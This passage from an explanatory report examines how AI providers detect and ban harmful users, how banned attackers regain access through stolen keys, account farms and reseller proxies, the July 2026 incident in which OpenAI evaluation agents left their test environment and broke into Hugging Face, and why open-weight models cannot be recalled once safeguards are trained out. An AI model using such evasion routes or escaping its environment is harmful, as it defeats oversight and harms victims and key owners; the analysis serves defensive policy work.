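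Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of scores for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They conclude that people who use AI for attacks are moving towards more dangerous activities, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

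How accounts were selected could also have contributed. The study includes only accounts that Anthropic knows a good deal about, and a more thorough investigation is likely to find more serious acts by the same user. Some real increase still seems likely, because the change is large and CrowdStrike, which doesn't rely on Anthropic's detection, also documented several agent-run campaigns in 2026.

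The study also helps explain why the worst users can be hard to notice. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, but it used only 30 of the catalogue's techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Unlike those accounts, it had an agent link the techniques into a whole operation and decide what to do next. A detector that counts suspicious techniques would not have singled this group out. Anthropic is now developing signals to detect autonomous work over many steps.

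### Why these figures do not give a detection rate

A provider's detection rate is the share of harmful accounts that it catches, and nobody knows how many harmful accounts there are. If Anthropic had caught exactly 832 and missed 100, its detection rate would be 89%. If it had missed 8,000, the rate would be 9%, and the published study would look the same. The total number caught is also missing, since the 832 are only some of the accounts that Anthropic banned.

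Times to detection have a similar problem, because a provider can measure them only for the accounts it detects. If a provider caught half of all harmful agents within a week and never noticed the rest, every detection time in its records would be a week or less. Published times would therefore make detection look faster than it is.

Providers also choose which cases to publish. They have an obvious reason to prefer cases that ended with a ban, and Anthropic's preference for novel cases probably makes the attackers it reports look more sophisticated than most. CrowdStrike's four cases instead skew towards people who were careless with their own servers. Combining the two collections would not produce a representative sample.

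A better estimate would require outside investigators and providers to compare lists of the campaigns they have found. If security companies had independently found 40 campaigns on a provider's models, and the provider had already banned the accounts behind ten of them, its detection rate for such campaigns would be about 25%. That estimate would be too high if careless operators are easier for both investigators and the provider to catch.

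Providers could also plant test accounts that behave like attackers and time how long their staff take to notice them. This would measure time to detection directly, because the provider knows when each test started. It is hard to make the tests resemble real attackers, who change their methods when a provider bans them.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI accidentally ran something like this test in July 2026, when agents from one of its own cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was the developer, provider and user, so most of the usual obstacles to detection, such as false identities, resellers and customer privacy agreements, were absent. It could have stopped the agents at any time without asking anyone.

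The intrusion still ran for about four days. Hugging Face contained it before OpenAI did, without knowing whose agents they were.

In four days, an agent can take about 34,600 steps at ten seconds a step. A criminal campaign described in Anthropic's September report attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about the same time.

One likely reason for the delay is that a cybersecurity evaluation is supposed to contain attacks. A classifier for attacks would have flagged much of the agents' normal work, so OpenAI would have learned little from another flag. The important sign was that the agents had left the test environment, which is easier to detect from the machines' network connections than from the text of the requests. OpenAI could more easily check those connections than a provider whose customer runs the harness.

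A company might cut off a customer's agent in less than four days, because it might watch its customers' traffic more closely than its own tests, and an attack stands out more in ordinary traffic. But OpenAI's ability to refuse every request did not help Hugging Face until someone at OpenAI knew there was a reason to use it. Hugging Face's own countermeasures did not depend on OpenAI, so they should have worked equally well against agents running on downloaded weights.

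## How banned users regain access: stolen keys, account farms and resellers

A ban closes one account or all of an organisation's accounts, but it keeps the user out only if the provider recognises them when they try again. If a banned user returns through another account, key or intermediary (re-entry), their agent may lose little progress, because an operator who still has the log of its work mainly needs a new key to continue.

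If a provider takes three weeks to detect an agent and the operator needs five hours to regain access, the agent loses about 1% of its running time in each cycle. It would lose a much larger share if regaining access took months, or if the provider recognised the returning operator within an hour.

Banned users can return by using a key stolen from another customer or an account from an account farm, which opens provider accounts in bulk under false or borrowed identities. They can also buy access from a reseller proxy, an unauthorised intermediary that passes its customers' requests to a provider through accounts or keys it controls. These businesses supply one another. For example, Anthropic describes brokers who sell stolen access to reseller networks, which use up each key and then replace it.

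### Stolen keys

Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024 for using someone else's paid access to a large language model. At first, many of the people doing this seem to have wanted a free chatbot. That summer Permiso, another security company, deliberately leaked the key to a decoy account. According to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*, the vast majority of the prompts sent to the account were sexual role-play.

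One early reseller charged $30 for 30 days of access. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) estimated that its customers used almost $50,000 worth of AI in 4.5 days, at the expense of the owners of the stolen keys. At that rate, the reseller would have needed about 11,000 subscribers to cover the providers' prices, but a snapshot showed 18 people using the service.

Attackers have since started running whole campaigns on stolen API keys. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who breaks into computers for political reasons) used stolen keys to run an entire month-long campaign against European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The attacker, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built a dark-web search engine for looking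 up people connected with the targeted political movement.

GTG-50029 switched between keys, and its requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners. Closing one of the owners' accounts would have cut off an honest customer and left the attacker with its other keys. At the three cents a step calculated for Claude Opus 5.5, one agent running non-stop for a month costs about $7,800. GTG-50029 ran several agents at once, so the owners may have paid considerably more.

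Other groups stole keys during their attacks. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014, used one for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity platform and continue an attack on a nonprofit they had already breached. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal operation, obtained an AI company's keys to several providers' models. It automatically switched from its own keys to the stolen ones, which it used against the same company and unrelated targets. Such a group can use keys from one break-in to carry out the next, so banning its original account no longer stops the campaign.

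Some attackers skip the provider's customers and look for AI models that their owners have left open to the internet. In summer 2026, Symantec's researchers caught one such agent with a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The operators sent the decoy their agent's complete instructions. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that the instructions were to find targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval, which would last nearly 12 days at ten seconds a step.

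Symantec's finding shows that the operators were trying to make account bans irrelevant, but not that they succeeded, because the decoy did not carry out the attacks. If the agent finds a company's paid account, the provider's records identify that company, but a model running on the company's own server may have no provider at all. Sysdig, which found an attack tool using such a server in June 2026, notes that there is no quota and no invoice. The owner of an exposed server can still disconnect it, but first has to notice that someone else is using it.

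### How long a stolen key lasts

Key owners often have a better chance than providers of noticing a theft because they know what their own software should be doing, but they can still miss it for a long time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a key stolen in March 2026, and the thief used it for three weeks (METR, 2026). The usage would have cost about $600,000 if the developer had not given METR free credits.

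METR is used to large, irregular bursts of activity, because its evaluations use many tokens and produce many spurious errors. It also wasn't paying for the tokens, so it received no bill, and at the time it couldn't set a spending limit on this kind of key. After discovering the theft, it added spending alerts where it could and began monitoring its keys for unusual use.

One harmful agent uses about $260 worth of tokens a day, while METR's thief used about $28,600 worth a day, enough for 110 such agents. If METR could overlook that for three weeks, a large software company could overlook one additional agent for much longer. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Crystal Morin of Sysdig warns that a thief who uses few tokens may go unnoticed.

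Resellers attract attention much sooner. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports findings by Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant on a resale service called Jet Night. A thief who supplied it with keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, and the victim's bill came to nearly a million dollars. Jet Night has announced several outages, which Google's researchers attribute to victims discovering the break-ins and revoking their keys. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* summarises a case from CrowdStrike's research in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service throttled the account. Many of the requests apparently came from a reseller's customers.

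An attacker who uses a stolen key alone and sparingly can expect to keep it longer than one who shares a reseller's keys with hundreds of other people. To get such a key, the attacker must either have the skill to steal it or find a seller who won't sell it to anyone else.

Stolen credentials for AI services are in large supply. Okta, a company that makes login systems, examined data that malware had collected from 5,871 infected computers and that criminals gave away as a free sample. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* reports 24 API keys for AI services that still worked and 561 login tokens for Anthropic accounts, 164 of which had not expired. A login token keeps a user signed in, so a thief who copies one may be able to use the account without a password. Some of these tokens would have failed, because a company can restrict its accounts to known network addresses or log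 out users whose data turns up in such collections.

A single break-in at a company that stores keys for many customers can expose all of them. OpenCode makes an open-source programming agent and runs a service called Console, where teams store their keys for several providers. On the night of October 16, 2026, attackers got into an old Console system. The breach affected 1.4% of Console users. Some reported unauthorised charges of hundreds of dollars, and several reported more than $1,000, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*.

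OpenCode confirmed the breach the next day. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that OpenCode notified the affected users and all three providers. Anthropic and Google blocked keys they considered compromised. OpenAI worked with OpenCode to restore customers' access and return the credits the attackers had used. The providers could act without studying prompts because OpenCode could tell them whose keys were at risk. OpenCode described the theft as part of a distillation attack, in which someone collects models' outputs to use as training data, but outside experts questioned whether there was proof of that.

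### Account farms

An account farm can keep operating despite frequent bans if it spends very little on each account. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes Poison Claude, a service that sells access to Anthropic's models for 5 to 15% of the official price per token. Its operators say they acquire accounts that come with free credits, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new cloud customers, and route each customer's requests through one of these accounts.

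A $100 credit sold at these rates brings in $5 to $15. Unless the operators lose money on each account, they must be getting accounts for less than that. When a provider bans an account, the operators lose at most the few dollars they could still have earned from it.

A single agent would use up an account's $100 of credit in about nine hours, so a provider that took a day to recognise the agent would be banning an empty account. Over three weeks, the agent would use $5,400 of credit from 54 accounts, and its operator would pay Poison Claude $270 to $810.

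Poison Claude had only 881 users, 872 of them active, when a configuration error exposed its user numbers to Okta. Ecomagent, a similar service that claims to use credits meant for startups, had fewer than 1,000 users. Okta found more than half a dozen such services and considers them a fraction of the market. Okta thinks the Chinese-language market is much larger, because American providers don't offer their strongest models in China.

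Some sellers also take on the risk of a ban. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* reports that sellers of stolen logins offer money-back guarantees and bulk discounts. These guarantees only help buyers if the seller is honest. Okta contacted one vendor who charged $40 for a newly created account at an AI video company, supposedly because a stolen account was more likely to get shut down. The offer was a scam, and a criminal forum had already banned the vendor for cheating customers.

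Farmed accounts can support a large fraud for at least two weeks. Over two weeks in April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages and talked with at least 25,000 users. The studio got access through reseller proxies and many throwaway organisations, all of which Anthropic banned along with accounts that the studio's employees held directly. Individual conversations didn't reveal the fraud because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. Anthropic says it often disrupts such accounts by looking for signs of account abuse. A provider may therefore be able to remove a harmful user because of how the account was created, even without understanding what the user is doing.

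### Reseller proxies

A provider can see a reseller's account and the requests that pass through it, but usually can't see which customer sent each one. In one of Anthropic's cases, an account that appeared to belong to a single user was relaying messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Together they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory.

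The research had legitimate uses, and Anthropic's classifiers did not block it. Whether a provider should help with such work depends largely on who is asking, and the relay concealed that. Anthropic found that the relay's operator shared network infrastructure with an account farm it had already banned, so the operator was either that farm, active again, or someone who used the same suppliers.

Mixing customers hides who they are better than it hides what they are doing, because a classifier can still read whatever history the harness sends with each step. An investigator will have more trouble finding a customer's earlier projects, because the reseller may have sent them through other accounts. If the provider closes the relay, every customer, including those who were only writing software, loses access until the reseller switches accounts. Kirk (2026) writes in *Inside the underground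 market for AI access* that stolen access makes it much harder for investigators to trace an attack to its source.

The customer can't easily see where the requests go either. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre, studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models without documenting how they obtain it. They searched the code behind research papers and found 17 such services, used in 187 papers. They then tested three popular services in depth, covering 24 endpoints (web addresses, each advertised as offering a particular model).

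In one test, which works like fingerprinting, the researchers sent each endpoint a set of chosen questions and compared its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed, and another three differed substantially from the official model. The effect on quality could be large. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official API, but about 37% through the three unofficial services.

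These tests covered only 3 of the 17 services, so the 45.83% result is not an estimate of how many resellers cheat. A failed fingerprint suggests that a service substituted another model but does not prove it, and a service that passes may still switch models later.

Substituting a weaker model can harm an agent more than a chat user, because an agent's errors accumulate. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of such tasks, while one that is right 97% of the time finishes about 5%. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the gap would usually be smaller. Still, an attacker who unknowingly bought the weaker model could lose most of the benefit of regaining access.

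Some resellers also steal from their customers. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude but sent the requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

### What the distillation campaigns show about bans

The largest known test of account bans comes from AI companies in China that wanted to train their own models on Claude's outputs. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, so the companies used networks of fraudulent accounts. BingX's *Anthropic details 24,000 fake Claude accounts and launches code security tool* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending over 16 million prompts through more than 24,000 accounts.

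The practice continued despite publicity and bans. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts, the first of which had nearly 5,000. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. The bans interrupted Alibaba's access for a period Anthropic doesn't specify, but did not end it.

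The campaigns differed greatly in how heavily they used each account. The last column below shows the average number of requests per account per day.

| Company | Accounts | Requests to Claude | Period | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | Peak day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | Ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
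| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | Ten days | About 6 |

Moonshot was passing on requests from its own customers, who thought they were using its Kimi models. Each account sent about six of these requests a day, fewer than many ordinary users send, though the accounts may have carried other traffic too. No sensible rate limit would stop this. Anthropic could find the network only by recognising what the accounts had in common.

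An agent that takes a step every ten seconds makes 8,640 requests a day. It would need ten accounts at Alibaba's peak rate of requests per account, or about 1,550 at Moonshot's rate, which is too many for most individuals to open but not for a reseller. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used were also sending requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an operator can apparently rent access to a network of this size without building one.

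These campaigns were in some respects easier to continue after a ban than an attack would be. Collecting training data takes mostly separate requests, so a few thousand failures hardly matter, whereas an agent in the middle of a break-in may need its next step within minutes. The companies behind the campaigns could also afford large reserves of accounts. But millions of similar requests form a pattern that a provider can search for, while a single agent's requests are harder to find because they are a tiny part of the traffic. Alibaba's return is strong evidence that a rich organisation can regain access after mass bans, but weaker evidence that a lone criminal could, since they would depend on resellers to have accounts in reserve.

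### How providers respond

Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them rather than ban them one at a time. A farm with 5,000 accounts can probably replace ten lost accounts a day, but if it loses all 5,000 in an hour, its customers lose access until it finds another pool. Tracing can also link apparently separate accounts to the same banned user. It works only on the connections a provider can find, and Alibaba still had its second pool when the first one closed.

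Identity checks should make farmed accounts more expensive, because each account needs a person whose identity documents will pass. Okta reports that in April 2026 Anthropic announced such checks for some new accounts. Anthropic can also require a check later if it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. But a criminal who steals a verified company's key doesn't have to pass the check, because the company already has.

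Okta recommends that AI providers require passkeys, login credentials tied to a device, when people sign up. It had not seen passkeys in any of the fake-signup campaigns it tracked, though that may be partly because few of the targeted services required them. Okta concedes that a determined person could still open an account by hand, but thinks the requirement would make bulk registration unprofitable. Okta sells login systems that support passkeys, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the claim is plausible for a farm that earns about $10 per account.

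A cheaper way to counter account farms like Poison Claude would be to give new customers less free credit. Without the credit, a farm has to pay the official price, steal keys or cheat its customers. Providers presumably keep offering free credit because it also attracts honest customers.

Providers and cloud companies search public code for keys that customers have published by mistake, but finding a key helps only if somebody disables it. Amazon detected Permiso's leaked key on the day it appeared in June 2024 and notified Permiso, but did not restrict the key until August 1. The heaviest use, more than 75,000 prompts in two days, began about 40 days after the leak, which would be after the restriction. Amazon said its services had worked as designed and that Permiso's researchers had deliberately ignored good security practice.

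According to Tech Newsday's *Researchers identify thousands of live Google API keys with Gemini access*, a Google spokesperson says the company now detects leaked keys and blocks attempts to use them with its Gemini models. The article also mentions a Reddit user who usually spent $180 a month and reported $82,314 in charges over two days on a stolen Google key. A provider could detect a jump like that without reading any requests, but automatically blocking the key risks breaking the software of a customer whose business has suddenly grown. Customers can set their own limits instead, since OpenAI and Anthropic both let them cap spending on a key. Short-lived keys also help because a thief has less time to use or sell them.

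AI companies can share information to help stop banned users from moving to a competitor. After the dating-app case, Anthropic gave its findings to the other AI companies whose models the studio was using. Zhipu's campaign targeted two American developers, so it could have continued with one after losing access to the other. A warning can help only if the second company can connect it with an account. A banned customer's name is of little use if a reseller sends the requests. Network addresses and patterns of behaviour may work better, until the reseller changes them.

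Action against a reseller itself often depends on companies outside AI. Okta reported Poison Claude to Cloudflare, which was carrying the service's web traffic, and Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the main site. By mid-July, Cloudflare had declined to act on a second web address belonging to the service.

### What evasion still costs an attacker

Price does little to deter a banned attacker from returning, because illicit access can cost less than legitimate access. An agent that would cost $5,400 to run for three weeks at Anthropic's prices costs under $1,000 through Poison Claude and nothing on a key the attacker has stolen. Jet Night's unlimited plan costs about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. An attacker who wants a private pool of accounts, rather than one shared with strangers, must pay more.

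Regaining access probably takes longest after the first ban, when the attacker has to find a seller who isn't a fraud. Someone who already uses a reseller may not notice a ban, because the reseller can send the next request through a different account. Nobody outside the providers knows how many banned users return or how long it takes them.

Reliability is a larger problem. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they finished their paper, and unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17. If a reseller's service failed during a break-in, the attacker could be left with a half-finished job and the victim could have time to respond. Careful attackers can reduce this risk by keeping access to several services or models, but they then have to deal with more people who might cheat them.

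Banned users who go through a reseller also give up some secrecy, because the reseller can read every prompt and answer, including victims' names and any stolen passwords the agent handles. This can leave a complete record of an attack with a criminal, even if the attacker stays hidden from the provider. Some resellers save these exchanges and sell them to AI companies as training data, and transcripts bought from such resellers were used in the SenseTime campaign. Attackers who use stolen keys without a reseller avoid this exposure, but the provider may still log their requests. Anthropic reconstructed much of GTG-50029's campaign even though the attacker never paid for an account.

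Users who regain access also still face the model's safeguards. Anthropic found a bird-flu researcher who had got past its regional restrictions by using Claude through American servers. The biology classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models still blocked the work. All of the exchanges took place on two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which mainly provided clerical help.

The same seems to be true of the strongest models in cybersecurity. Zhipu tried to collect examples of Claude Fable's hacking abilities, gave up because of its safeguards, and moved to Opus 4.6 and another company's model. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved the Fable or Mythos models. This evidence is limited because the report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and Fable 5 only came out in June. Resellers may well catch up. The grant application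 on orthopoxviruses already went through Opus 5, a much stronger model than the bird-flu researcher could use.

Models with fewer safeguards are harder to buy in bulk, because only selected customers have them. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. But the restriction depends on the security of everyone who has access. According to Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, a small group of outsiders reached the restricted Mythos model on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026, partly through shared accounts and keys at a contractor. OpenAI now requires members of its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity to log in with passkeys or physical security keys. The key stolen from METR worked only for public models. METR stores its keys for unreleased and less restricted models separately,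 and believes the thief never reached them.

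## What it means that released weights cannot be recalled

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using the model without an account, key or reseller. People usually call releasing weights irrevocable, but they mean several different things by it.

In the strict sense, a release is irrevocable if the developer has no way to stop everyone who holds a copy from running it. This becomes true as soon as somebody who won't delete the model has downloaded it. Until then, the developer can undo the release by taking the files down. Afterwards, the developer can reduce the number of copies but can never be sure that none are left.

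A popular model quickly becomes impossible to recall. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is downloaded from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month, or about 70 times a minute. Many of these downloads are probably companies' servers fetching the same files again, so far fewer people hold a copy. But if 100,000 people held copies and 99.9% of them deleted the model at OpenAI's request, the remaining 100 could still run it, and any of them could upload it again.

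### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that a developer can't take back open weights may mean any of the four claims in this table.

| Claim | Open-weight model | Closed model on an API |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can't delete other people's copies | True | Users have no copies, unless someone has stolen the weights |
| The developer can't make users adopt a fix | True | False, because the provider can change the model for everyone |
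| The developer can't see how people use the model | True, except on its own API | Partly true |
| Nobody can undo the harm already done | True of much harm | Equally true |

Only the claims about copies and fixes are strictly about recall. Zhang likewise lists the inability to rescind access to open weights separately from the inability to monitor their use.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that an update to an open-weight model works only if the people building on it choose to install it. An honest company and an attacker both have a reason to install an update that stops an agent from accidentally deleting files, but the attacker will keep the old version if the update makes the model refuse to help with break-ins. Voluntary fixes can therefore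 prevent many accidents, but they do little against deliberate misuse.

Being able to see how people use a model doesn't mean being able to stop them. If OpenAI could read every prompt sent to gpt-oss-120b, it could warn victims and help the police, but the self-hosted agents would keep running. Providers of closed models may also be unable to see how people use them, because of resellers or zero-retention agreements, but they can still refuse requests.

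The claim about harm doesn't distinguish the two kinds of model at all. A stolen mailbox stays stolen whichever kind the thief used.

### What happened when developers tried

Meta was among the first to lose control of a large language model's weights. In February 2023 it offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later somebody posted the weights as a torrent, which people download from one another's computers rather than from a central site. Meta had copies and download tools removed from some websites, but it could not delete the files from downloaders' computers. The takedowns made LLaMA less convenient to get, and its research-only licence discouraged companies from building products on it. That July, Meta published a successor that most companies could use legally.

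In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM-2, then realised they had skipped a required test for toxic output and deleted it the same day. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face.

The deletion also made the model more popular. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B* describes a surge of interest from people who assumed that the model must be toxic. OctoAI, a hosting company that had just started serving WizardLM-2, kept serving it and had another company test it for toxicity. The model scored 98.33 out of 100 (higher is better), compared with 89.46 for Mixtral-8x22B, the open-weight model Microsoft had built it from. OctoAI had an interest in a good result because it was selling access to WizardLM-2.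 But if the scores are roughly right, Microsoft withdrew a model that was less toxic than Mixtral-8x22B, which stayed available.

On August 25, 2025, Microsoft published a text-to-speech model that could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among up to four speakers. According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company then found people using it in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent", and on September 5 it announced that it had removed the code. A volunteer group, vibevoice-community (2025), dates its public backup to September 4 and has since added unofficial code for training the model further, for example on a new voice. Microsoft's removal therefore did not stop others from distributing the model or developing it further.

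The removal wasn't complete either. The 1.5B version, the smaller of two, is still in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face. Microsoft had more success with a replacement, a real-time speech model published in December 2025 that, according to vibevoice-community, cannot clone voices. The collection lists 649,000 downloads for the new model and 35,100 for the old one. Many of the new model's users may have wanted it for its speed, and the count leaves out copies from other sites. Still, most people who now download a speech model from Microsoft seem to get one that can't clone voices.

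One person with a copy can make a removed model available again. Microsoft released its image model Mage-Flow on July 22, 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), and later took it off Hugging Face. A user who had archived the model uploaded an unmodified copy to the same site, on a page titled *Mage-Flow*, crediting Microsoft and stating that the licence permits this.

These cases probably make withdrawal look less effective than it is, because nobody writes about it when a developer deletes an obscure model and no copies remain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says a developer can't roll back an open release but can still slow its spread by halting downloads. Halting downloads mainly affects people who would have tried the model out of curiosity, since someone who wants it for an attack can spend ten minutes looking for a mirror.

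### The same problem with a hosted model

When OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to an older version, its customers didn't have to do anything. If OpenAI found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, it could only publish a corrected version and ask people to switch.

Anthropic temporarily suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after an order from the US government. AI Central's *Grounded* reports that requests to both models were returning errors by 9:59 pm, a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived. A developer of open weights can't suspend copies that others have already downloaded while it works on a fix.

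NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls* reports that, in Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could find the software vulnerabilities that prompted the US export-control order. One was Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which usually publishes the weights of its Kimi models. If this ability had been too dangerous for public use, the order would have removed it from Anthropic's service within hours, but no order to Moonshot could have removed it from computers that already had a copy of Kimi.

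### Licences and built-in safeguards

Many developers publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. A licence gives the developer grounds to sue, which is useful against an identifiable company with something to lose but does little against an anonymous criminal or a foreign army. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

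A permissive licence can make withdrawal harder. Microsoft released both VibeVoice and Mage-Flow under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the files, so the people who put them back online did not breach it. A more restrictive licence would have given Microsoft a better case for asking websites to remove the copies, as Meta did with LLaMA. Removing them would have made the models harder to find, but would not have affected anyone who had already downloaded them.

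Safeguards inside the model don't depend on finding the user, but anyone with the weights can train or edit them out. Casper and colleagues report that even the most resistant methods have lasted only several hundred steps of further training in outside tests. People do this openly. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counts more than 6,500 models on the site in July 2026 with labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed. Many are presumably variants of the same few models, and some people download them just because they want a chatbot that refuses less.

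A developer can't recall released weights, but has a better chance of preventing misuse if the model never learns the dangerous material. In research by the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, removing harmful documents from the training data was over ten times more effective at resisting malicious retraining than defences added later.

Filtering has worked best for whole scientific fields, particularly dangerous biology, although one attempt there on gpt-oss was ineffective. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. It may also protect less well against agents than against chatbots. Casper and colleagues describe a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats but could answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. An agent with a browser can search for that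 paper. A model that lacks knowledge of a subject is probably worse at searching for information about it, as people are, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

### What a legal order to recall a model could do

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where this is necessary and appropriate. Under the Act, a provider is the company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, even for free. The Commission can therefore make this request to the developer of an open-weight model.

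The Commission has been able to use this power since August 2, 2026. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that it will try technical discussions with a company first and use its formal powers if the discussions aren't enough. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes formal powers that escalate from demanding documents to evaluating the model to requesting measures, the most extreme of which are withdrawal and recall. The Commission can back these powers with a fine of up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

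The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the EU AI Act's definitions, defines recall only for AI systems, meaning products built on models, and not for models themselves. Recalling a system means any measure meant to get it returned to the provider, take it out of service or disable it. Withdrawing a system means any measure meant to stop it from being supplied further. If the Commission applies the same definitions to models, a developer would only have to attempt a recall, and could comply fully while thousands of copies kept running.

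For a closed model this makes no difference, since the provider can switch it off. With open weights, a developer could delete its own download pages, stop serving the model, warn the customers it knows of, ask other sites to remove their copies and offer a replacement. A European bank using the model would probably switch to the replacement. Someone running a private copy at home wouldn't have to, because the request is addressed to the provider. Even a hobbyist who uploads the weights again may be outside the rules, since the Act counts a model as made available on the market only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

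The procedure is also slow compared with the spread of a popular model. If the Commission spent two months in discussions with the developer of a model as popular as gpt-oss-120b, people would download the model another 6 million times. Christoph adds that the unit responsible for the riskiest models is small. The discussions may be more useful for the next model than for the one under investigation, because the Commission can legally bind a company to commitments it offers during them. A developer could commit to offering its next model only through an API until outside testers had finished evaluating it.

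### Cases between open and closed

A developer can recall a closed model only as long as it keeps the weights secure. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic could still update, monitor and suspend the official service, but not the stolen copy. The foreign government would have good reason to keep the weights to itself, which would limit the number of users but not what they could do with the model. If it published the weights, the model would in effect become open-weight.

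Weights released through gated downloads, where the owner approves each applicant, still cannot be recalled. The owner can stop new downloads at any time, but anyone who has already downloaded the model keeps a complete copy. The owner does have a list of the people it approved, so it can warn them about a fault or sue one who breaks the licence. But a single applicant out of thousands can make that list nearly useless by leaking the weights, as happened with LLaMA's gated release.

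Staged release postpones the irrevocable step of publishing the weights. The developer first offers the model through an API, watches how people use it, and can cancel publication if it finds problems. This catches faults that ordinary users run into, such as excessive flattery. It is less likely to reveal what a patient attacker would do, because an attacker who knows the weights are coming can wait for them. People may also get more out of a model later. Casper and colleagues note that a little extra training and longer reasoning can raise a model's abilities well above what its developer advertised. A trial period can't show the effects of techniques that are invented after it ends.

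There are ways to let people run part of a model on their own machines while the developer keeps the ability to stop it. Casper and colleagues discuss three of them:

- In a split deployment, the user's computer runs some layers of the model and the developer's server runs the rest. If the developer switches off the server, the user's part is useless by itself. The two computers have to communicate for every piece of text the model generates, which makes it slow, and users may be able to reconstruct the missing layers.
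- Hardware locking ties the model to approved, secure chips. The user has to have such chips, and many smaller organisations don't.
- With homomorphic encryption, the user holds an encrypted model that accepts only inputs encrypted by the developer, so the developer can refuse to encrypt any more. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and gpt-oss-120b is more than a thousand times larger.

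None of these counts as an open-weight release, because the user can't run the whole model independently. These arrangements could replace an API during a trial period, but they are incompatible with the full independence that makes people want open weights.

An old model that hardly anyone uses is still irrevocable in the strict sense. Copies disappear as people clear their disks and websites close, and in time the last one may be gone, but the developer has no way of finding out. The person who restored Mage-Flow had kept it in a private archive that Microsoft couldn't have known about. As a model ages, fewer people are likely to run it, so it matters less that the developer can't stop them.

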